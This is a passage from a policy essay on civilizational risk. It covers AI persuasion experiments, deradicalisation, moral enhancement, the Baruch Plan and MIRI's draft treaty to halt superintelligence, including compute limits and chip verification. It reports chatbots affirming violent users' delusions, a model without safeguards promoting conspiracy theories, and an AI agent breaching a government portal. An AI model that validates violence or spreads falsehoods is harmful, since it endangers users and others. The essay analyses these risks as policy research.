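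He gives no formula, but one follows from his assumption. Let *R* be the number of attackers in the residual and *N* the number needed for devastation. Suppose that log *N* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0, where one attacker is enough, and log *B*, where *B* is some upper bound larger than *R*. Devastation happens if *N* is no larger than *R*, and the probability of that is

log *R* / log *B*

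If persuasion halves the residual, the probability falls to (log *R* − log 2) / log *B*. As a share of the original risk, the reduction is

log 2 / log *R*

The bound *B* cancels out, so nobody has to guess it. With one attacker per million people, *R* is 8,000 and the reduction is 7.7 per cent. Bostrom's range of 5 to 10 per cent corresponds to a residual of between about a million people and about a thousand. The same reasoning gives the effect of other reductions:

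| Share of attackers removed | Attackers left | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,400 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 7.7% |
| 90% | 800 | 26% |
| 98.9% | 89 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |

Even a programme that changed the minds of nine in ten attackers, which would be an astonishing success, would leave about three quarters of the risk. The formula also slightly overstates the benefit of persuasion when few attackers remain, because it gives a single attacker no chance of success, although one is enough for the worst pathogens.

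The result depends on the assumption about *N*, which can be wrong in either direction. The weakest of the five weapons in Bostrom's illustration kills a million people per attacker, so 1,200 successful attacks would cause devastation. If everyone who tries succeeds, halving the residual from 8,000 attackers to 4,000 achieves nothing for any of the five weapons. But if a government somehow knew that a particular weapon needed 5,000 attackers to cause devastation, the same halving would remove that danger completely.

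Persuasion also helps more where other measures already work. If the police stop 99 per cent of 8,000 would-be attackers, 80 get through. Halving that number through persuasion cuts the risk by log 2 / log 80, or 16 per cent, about twice the reduction it would bring without the police.

Bostrom makes an exception for weapons that only a few specialists can use at first. Suppose 1,000 scientists have the skills to make a new pathogen, and one release is enough to cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million would attack, the chance that the group contains an attacker is about one in a thousand, and halving the rate of attackers halves that chance. If a million people have the skills, the chance is 63 per cent, and halving the rate lowers it to 39 per cent. Once everyone has them, there is almost certain to be an attacker either way. For the early period, Bostrom suggests screening applicants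 to the relevant laboratories more closely. He thinks this might make a real difference for a few years, during which governments could prepare something more lasting.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI can change stubborn minds concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American volunteers to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. Most then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and told to argue them out of the theory. The control group talked to the same model about something neutral. The conversations took about eight minutes.

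In the first experiment, belief fell by 21 per cent among participants whose theory the model disputed, and by 1 per cent in the control group. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points on the scale. More than a quarter of the treated believers ended up below 50, so they now thought the theory more likely false than true, compared with 2 per cent of the controls. A second experiment with slightly different questions found a difference of 12.3 points. When the researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not measurably faded.

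Those figures come from the paper as first published, and the journal *Science* has since attached a warning to it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected dataset, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted on 29 September 2026, has 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20 per cent. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. That is more reassuring than the reanalysis, because errors in one team's data can't affect another team's experiment.

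Most of the other follow-ups come from the original team. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extends the method to a very old prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, by Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), applies it to theories about events that are still unfolding. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, also lists a study in which the dialogues worked even when participants thought the AI was human.

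Facts can evidently weaken many people's belief in conspiracy theories. This result surprised psychologists because a popular account holds that people believe such theories to satisfy a need, such as a need for certainty or control, and that facts therefore can't change their minds. But the effect was weakest in the people who most resemble committed extremists. Among those who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview, it was only 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). The effect was also smaller among people with little trust in institutions or in AI.

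### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Political opinions are a harder test of AI persuasion than conspiracy theories, which are mostly false and so easier for an AI to rebut with facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

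The size of the model mattered less than what its operators did with it. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the largest then available would shift opinions by only another 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size, but that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage, were 3.5 points apart. In one of the researchers' own methods, a model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A cult or terrorist group could use the same method on its own computer.

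Giving the model personal data about its audience added less than half a point on average. This result may be compatible with the conspiracy experiments, which relied on tailored arguments. Any conversation is tailored to some extent, since the model replies to what the person has just said. The instruction to supply a lot of facts and evidence helped most, but it also made some of the models less truthful. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

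In June 2026 a related team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After the debaters had practised against the same AI, it still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. Of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, none was higher than the average for AI.

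The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' impressions of whether their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to whether it had.

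A later revision of the paper reports that after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to practically nothing. These effects faded much faster than those in the conspiracy experiments, although those experiments stopped after two months. Perhaps people who learn that a factual claim is false have less reason to change back than people who have heard one side of a continuing political argument. If so, a would-be attacker's hatred of a government might return sooner than a belief in a faked moon landing. Either way, a would-be attacker has to stay persuaded for life, so one conversation would hardly be enough.

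The same decay weakens the case for using AI to remedy Type-2b vulnerabilities by making everyone a little more altruistic. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity. If persuasion raised that threshold from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those figures. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat with AI made people give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a neutral chat did, while professional canvassers raised 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

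### From a changed mind to a cancelled attack

None of these experiments measured violence, so they don't show that a drop in belief leads to fewer attacks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's effects on people's opinions and actions. AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But across versions of the AI, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing. The fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures.

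The extra signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among people who did not. If violence works in the same way, AI may be better at pushing a sympathizer to act than at winning over a committed enemy. The comparison is very uncertain, because signing a petition takes almost no effort or risk, while killing people usually ruins the attacker's own life.

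A bigger problem is that the participants in these studies were paid volunteers, while someone secretly planning mass murder has good reasons to avoid a conversation about his beliefs. Suppose, generously, that one attacker in ten agrees to talk, that a quarter of those change their minds, as in the first conspiracy experiment, and that all who do so give up their plans for good. Of 8,000 attackers, 800 would talk and 200 would stop. By the formula above, this would cut Type-1 risk by about 0.3 per cent.

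The same programme would look much better against ordinary terrorism. If each attacker kills ten people, dissuading 200 of them saves 2,000 lives, and the conversations cost very little. The logarithm matters only when the few attackers who remain can do nearly all the damage.

Some dangerous people talk to chatbots without being invited to, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. A model could argue against such a user's plan for as long as the user kept talking, whereas banning the user would rule this out. But the user could leave for a more agreeable chatbot, and a fair trial would need a comparison group of people with violent plans whom the model did not try to dissuade, which ethics committees are unlikely to approve.

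Whether evidence can dissuade an attacker also depends on the attacker's motive. In his thought experiment about easily made nuclear bombs, Bostrom lists nihilists, extortionists, people who want to avenge a defeat and people who just want to see what would happen. Evidence might dissuade someone seeking revenge if the grievance rests on a falsehood. It seems less likely to dissuade a nihilist, who may fully understand the consequences of the bomb and want them.

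### What deradicalization programmes have achieved

Governments have tried for decades to change extremists' minds in person. Some programmes aim at deradicalization, a change of belief, and others only at disengagement, in which a person gives up violence but may keep the ideology. Unlike the AI experiments, these programmes deal with people who have joined violent groups, and their success depends on whether those people go back.

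Few deradicalisation programmes have comparison groups, so most of their success rates are hard to interpret. Saudi Arabia's programme, which combines religious counselling with money and help in finding work, had a reputation for almost perfect results in its early years, but in February 2009 the Saudi government published a list of 85 wanted militants, 11 of whom had passed through the programme after leaving Guantánamo Bay. Even a low rate of reoffending would prove little, because released terrorists seem to return to terrorism fairly rarely anyway, and the authorities often choose the more promising prisoners for release. Exit programmes for neo-Nazis, such as EXIT-Deutschland in Germany, mostly help people who have already decided to leave, so many of their clients might have left without them.

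One of the better evaluations, *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber et al., 2018), compared former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka who went through a full rehabilitation programme with others who received very little of it. Extremist attitudes fell more in the first group. But the government had not assigned people to the groups at random, and it had just destroyed the organization they had fought for. This study, too, relied on questionnaire answers to measure the outcome.

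Most countries may have too few released terrorists to establish whether a programme reduces reoffending. If 5 per cent would reoffend without the programme and 2.5 per cent with it, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Few governments have 1,800 convicted terrorists to release, and fewer would agree to assign them to the programme at random.

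Questionnaires are also less reliable when the respondent is dangerous, because a person planning an attack gains a lot by appearing to have changed. Usman Khan, a British man convicted over a terrorist plot, had taken part in two such programmes, one in prison and one after his release. In November 2019 he killed two people at a conference on prisoner education near London Bridge, to which the organizers had invited him as a former student. An AI programme that decided whom to trust by asking people to rate their beliefs from 0 to 100 would have the same weakness. A prisoner who hopes for release has a much stronger reason to lie about his intentions than a volunteer in an anonymous survey has to lie about the moon landing.

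### Chatbots that make intentions worse

Conversations with AI can talk people into false beliefs as well as out of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent, and after the conversation the participant wrote about the need to stand up to people in power.

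In the experiment, a second conversation correcting the false claims lowered average belief to below where it had started. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, and left the model roughly as good at debunking. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. But the researchers told the model which side to take in all these tests, so the results don't show how often a chatbot reinforces a delusion without such instructions.

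Individual cases suggest that chatbots can encourage violence. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the app Replika, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut, after posting conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with his belief that people around him, including her, were plotting against him. Both men were seriously mentally ill, and either might have become violent without a chatbot. These cases can't show how common such encouragement is among hundreds of millions of users, or how many people chatbots have calmed down.

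Because Type-1 risk grows with the logarithm of the residual, chatbots that doubled the residual from 8,000 people to 16,000 would raise the risk by 7.7 per cent, the same amount that halving it from 8,000 would remove. The effect on ordinary murders could be far larger. Among the few specialists who can use a new weapon, twice as many attackers would mean about twice the risk. A chatbot that flatters a disturbed virologist is therefore more dangerous to civilization than one that flatters many thousands of people without laboratory skills.

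### Re-engineering human motives

Bostrom allows that preference modification could do more if it meant "radically re-engineering human nature on a fully global scale". The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend something like this, most fully in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple weapons, so people care strongly about those near them and very little about distant strangers or future generations. Better technology makes that psychology more dangerous, because it is easier to do harm than to do good on the same scale. They conclude that humanity should seek ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice by biological means, such as drugs or genetic changes, alongside ordinary moral education.

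They accept that no treatment of this kind exists yet. Some early hopes rested on oxytocin, a hormone that made people more trusting in experiments, but it may mainly increase trust in members of their own group, which would not help with an attacker who hates everyone else. A treatment would also have to reach and work on almost every would-be attacker. Even if it reached everybody and worked on 99 attackers in 100, the remaining 80 would still pose nearly half the original risk.

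A voluntary treatment would work much less well, because the people who most need it are the least likely to ask for it. Persson and Savulescu recognized this problem in a 2008 article, where they argued that if moral enhancement became safe and effective, it should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water supply. The philosopher John Harris objected that this would take away the freedom to do wrong, and that doing right has little value without it. One of their replies was an imaginary "God Machine", which leaves people free in almost everything and intervenes in the brain only when someone forms the intention to do something terrible, such as murder. Harris's objection has some force against a drug that changes a person's whole character, but it seems weaker against a machine that blocks only mass murder, since few people would mind losing that freedom.

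But the God Machine is a form of preventive policing that acts on people's intentions. Somebody has to write the list of forbidden intentions and be able to revise it, and a ruler could prevent any rebellion by adding it to the list. Persson and Savulescu also recognize that the people who administer moral enhancement would need it themselves, and would have to begin without it.

AI persuasion raises the same worry in a milder form that is already technically possible. The conspiracy experiments suggest that committed believers are harder to move than others, so a system that could dissuade nearly all would-be mass murderers could presumably also turn most ordinary citizens towards or against a party, a war or a ruler. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study of expert persuaders that such power could go to whoever has the best models, or to the companies that build them and decide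 which positions they will argue for. Equal access would not remove the second danger, because even if two candidates used the same model, its developer could still decide what it would say for either of them.

People can close a chat window, and short attention spans, rival messages and the rapid decay of the effects, among other things, now limit what a persuader can achieve. A government that wanted persuasion to work on the apocalyptic residual would have to make the conversations compulsory, repeat them for years and keep contrary voices away. Xinjiang's camps, which used human instructors, had much the same official purpose of steering people away from extremism. An AI system would be cheaper and less visibly cruel than the camps, which might make it easier for a government to extend the treatment to everyone.

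The instruction to argue truthfully offers some protection, since it weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories much more than the debunking of them. It would do less to protect political opponents, because a ruler can present only the accurate facts that help their case, and many disputes about how to live do not depend on facts. It also works only while whoever runs the model leaves it in place.

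## International control: the Baruch Plan and agreements to limit AI

Policing or persuading individuals does not stop two governments from racing to build the same weapon. Bostrom's remedy for such races is global governance. The boldest attempt came in 1946, when the United States offered to put its atomic bombs under an international authority, but the plan had failed by the end of the year. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, have now drafted a comparable treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every cognitive task. AI could make such a treaty easier to verify, but governments had other reasons to refuse in 1946, most of which still apply.

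### An authority to own the atom

The American offer grew out of a March 1946 report to the State Department by consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the consultants thought inspection alone would never be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own all the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. States could still build power stations, using material that the consultants wrongly believed could be made useless for bombs. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

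Ownership would have made cheating easier to recognize. If only the Authority may mine uranium, an inspector who finds a national uranium mine doesn't have to work out what it is for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch left mining and refining to private companies. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Security Council veto. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

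The order of the steps also favoured the Americans. The Soviet Union would first have to submit to a survey of its uranium. The United States would give up its bombs last and could keep making them until then.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the bomb at once and destroy their stocks within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States found this unacceptable because it was the only country with bombs to destroy.

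In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto because the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

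### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

One cause was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. The order Gromyko proposed was just as lopsided. When only one side has the bomb, any order leaves one of them exposed for a while.

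Verification would have been a problem even with good instruments, because monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown their bombers where to strike. The Soviets had reason to worry about this. Several American generals favoured using force before Moscow had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. The Americans held back partly because they knew so little about where the Soviet facilities were that they had great difficulty choosing targets. Better verification might therefore have made war more likely.

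The American monopoly also weakened the case in Washington for compromise. Many officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and that their lead would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed Soviet industry was far too backward to catch up soon. Stalin had fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

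Distrust between the two governments made these problems worse. They were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered Soviet spies in their atomic project, though historians disagree about how much the spying affected policy.

The American monopoly and Stalin's determination probably mattered most, because neither a fairer sequence of steps nor better instruments would have removed them. If both sides could have measured the output of every reactor from space, Stalin would not have had to admit inspectors, but he would still have wanted a bomb, and the Americans would still have wanted to keep theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe think only radically different circumstances could have saved international control, such as equal military power on both sides, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

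The veto, on which Baruch focused much of his effort, was probably irrelevant. As Wallace pointed out, if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, regardless of how it voted.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the MIRI proposal in fifteen articles with commentary. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could well kill everyone, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

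Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits computation rather than capabilities. It measures computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one elementary calculation on a chip.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the code and data |
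| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, took about three times the maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. People would be allowed to keep using these models but not to substantially improve them.

To enforce the limits, the agreement would give states 120 days to move their AI chips into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor them. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

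The draft would also have states ban or control research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of the previous year's level, so a limit on computation alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

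A council of the United States and China would govern all this and could admit other countries. A state that suspected a violation could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first. The others could still attack it if it started again.

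### Objections to the draft

The treaty would bring back the veto that Baruch tried to abolish. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Wallace's argument suggests that this matters less than it seems, because a refusal would be suspicious and would not stop the other side from acting. But the treaty would then depend on whether one nuclear power was willing to bomb another's data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear state that had already broken the rest of the agreement could not be relied on to keep its promise not to retaliate.

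Another objection is that leaving the chips in existence makes it too easy to break out of the agreement. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, a government that took over 100,000 H100s on its own soil could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. That leaves the other side very little time for sanctions. If states destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and admit they may have struck the wrong balance.

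Other countries would have little say, because the two council members could amend the treaty between themselves and the amendments would bind everyone. The draft needs worldwide coverage because a narrower halt would not last. Its authors estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint halt would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. But if two governments could impose rules on nearly 200, the arrangement would be close to rule by a single dominant power.

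Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to centralize chips and track researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a few people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence that nobody could resist. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is fifty years away, governments would gain these powers with little benefit.

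The agreement would change only one of the three features of the semi-anarchic condition, and only for one technology. It would deal with the Type-2a race to build superintelligence and slow the spread of models that could help a lone attacker, but states could still compete over everything else.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to find the chips and then determine what the chips are being used for. The table shows how the task of finding them depends on the size of the cluster. The training times use the authors' assumptions about chip speed and ignore the losses from linking many chips together. The electricity figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

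| H100 chips | Electricity | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | 32 years | Hard |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could thus exceed the legal limit in less than two weeks, and inspectors might well miss it. But a run a hundred times larger would take three years, during which an electricity bill or an unhappy engineer could reveal it. This may be good enough if only runs far above the limit are dangerous, as the authors hope, but not if a better algorithm made a run of 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous.

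The largest data centres are easy to find because of their size, heat and power lines. Governments can look for smaller ones using sales records, compulsory registration and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. However, China is building its own supply chain and would have to open it to inspection.

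These judgements about what is easy and hard come from supporters of the treaty. They are plausible, but they are based on reasoning about supply chains and electricity rather than on a test in which a state tried its best to hide chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Power and heat readings from outside a data centre show that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so inspectors could restrict it by allowing only slow connections between chips. They could also ask the operator to declare each job, and check the declarations by rerunning a sample of jobs on a computer they trust and comparing the results.

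Both methods require someone on site. Chips that securely report their own use would remove that need, but the draft relies on a 2024 estimate that they would take two to five years to develop, and a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. For now, inspectors would have to be on site or the machines would have to be off. The IAEA provides a good precedent for this kind of monitoring, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world. Unlike uranium, however, AI chips become three times as useful every year as better algorithms are published.

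It is much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing harmless work or helping to design its successor. In August 2025 the authors thought that models weren't yet good enough at research for this to matter much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and it becomes less reliable as AI research agents improve.

### What AI could add to verification

AI could help most with the search for hidden chips. Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings that use enough electricity to hide 1,000 chips, and one of them does. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections per country per year. If inspectors chose buildings at random, they would have a 0.4 per cent chance of visiting the right one. If software compared satellite images, heat readings, customs records and electricity use, and cut the list to 100 without losing the right building, the chance would rise to 20 per cent. If it cut the list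 to 20, they would be certain to visit it. These numbers are invented, but they show why better analysis can be worth more than additional inspectors.

The software needn't be nearly as accurate as the Panopticon, because a false alarm would only lead to one unnecessary visit to a warehouse, and a large project has to stay hidden for months. It could still fail systematically. A government that knew what the software looked for could put its chips inside a steelworks or a military base, or use its own AI to generate thousands of consistent false records.

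AI might also ease the old conflict between openness and security. An American inspector who reads Chinese training code learns Chinese secrets. Under an approach called structured transparency, an AI model could check the code instead, output only whether it complied with the agreement, and then be erased. Both governments would have to be confident that the model had no hidden instructions and could not leak secrets through its answers, but nobody can yet examine a large model well enough to guarantee that.

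No such system would remove the other fear of 1946, that inspections would reveal targets. The draft even describes it as an advantage that chips in declared facilities are easier to disable.

### The reasons to cheat that remain

Better verification deals with one motive for breaking an agreement, the fear that the other side is already breaking it. Let *q* be the probability that a rival is secretly building superintelligence, *L* the harm from being left behind, and *R* the expected harm from joining a race. A government that only wants to be safe will race if

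*q* × *L* > *R*

If being left behind is ten times as bad as racing, a government will race once it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 10 per cent. Inspections that lowered its estimate from 30 per cent to 1 per cent would remove its reason to race.

A government that expects to dominate the world with superintelligence has a reason to build it even if it knows that its rival is complying with an agreement to limit AI. This temptation may be stronger than it was with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that further warheads add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but that nobody has identified a similar point beyond which more advanced AI would add little.

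Detection deters such a government only if other states act on it. If they would act on one detected violation in five, raising the detection rate from 50 to 99 per cent raises the chance that they act against a violator only from 10 to about 20 per cent. North Korea openly left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 despite the threat of sanctions. The United States accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and withdrew in 2019, which ended the treaty without removing the missiles. States could try to make punishment automatic by handing enforcement to an AI system, but they would first have to agree to be bound by it.

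A government may also break an agreement for reasons that have little to do with its rival, such as an election, pressure from its own companies, or a belief that the danger is exaggerated. That belief could matter a great deal. In 1946 governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but a government that doubts superintelligence is dangerous will see no benefit in a treaty to limit it.

The situation is more hopeful than in 1946 in one respect, because neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on advanced AI. They are closer to the parity that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have made a fair bargain possible then.

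### Where diplomacy stood in November 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to anything close to the MIRI draft. After a late September summit in Washington, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), has nearly the same wording but uses the name "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't imply that the talks concern superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

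In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that before the channel can carry a useful warning, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country might qualify. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had already breached a government health data portal there. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

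*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, reports on a speech by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said that the United States and China are establishing a channel for dialogue on AI and expect to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Neither the channel nor the exchange would limit what anyone may build. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but the United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

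The dialogue also depends on the wider US-China relationship. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that it was one item in a package that included a $30 billion deal on tariffs. The accompanying trade truce was extended by only two months beyond 10 November.

Companies have also made promises. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between states. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary, legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Evaluators might uncover a dangerous model, but a company that agrees to slow down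 still has to worry about competitors that haven't, and the accord doesn't cover companies in China.

### Whether treaties can keep up

Arms control is usually slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991, which took effect in 1994. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit on computation can be out of date before anyone signs it. The table shows how much computation it would take, when talks end, to train a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when they began.

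| Length of talks | FLOP needed at the end | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 year | 3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 years | 1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 5 years | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 9 years | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Under an hour |

After five years, the run would need no approval under the draft and would fit on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. The trend is not reliable for as long as nine years, because the easy improvements may run out. But progress could also be faster than the trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of ordinary progress.

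Negotiators can save time by leaving out whatever they can't verify. American, British and Soviet diplomats had discussed a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, but they negotiated the final treaty in under two weeks in July 1963. They succeeded partly by exempting underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, and both superpowers went on testing underground for decades. A quick AI treaty might similarly cover only the giant data centres that satellites can find. That would restrain the largest projects for as long as they needed such facilities.

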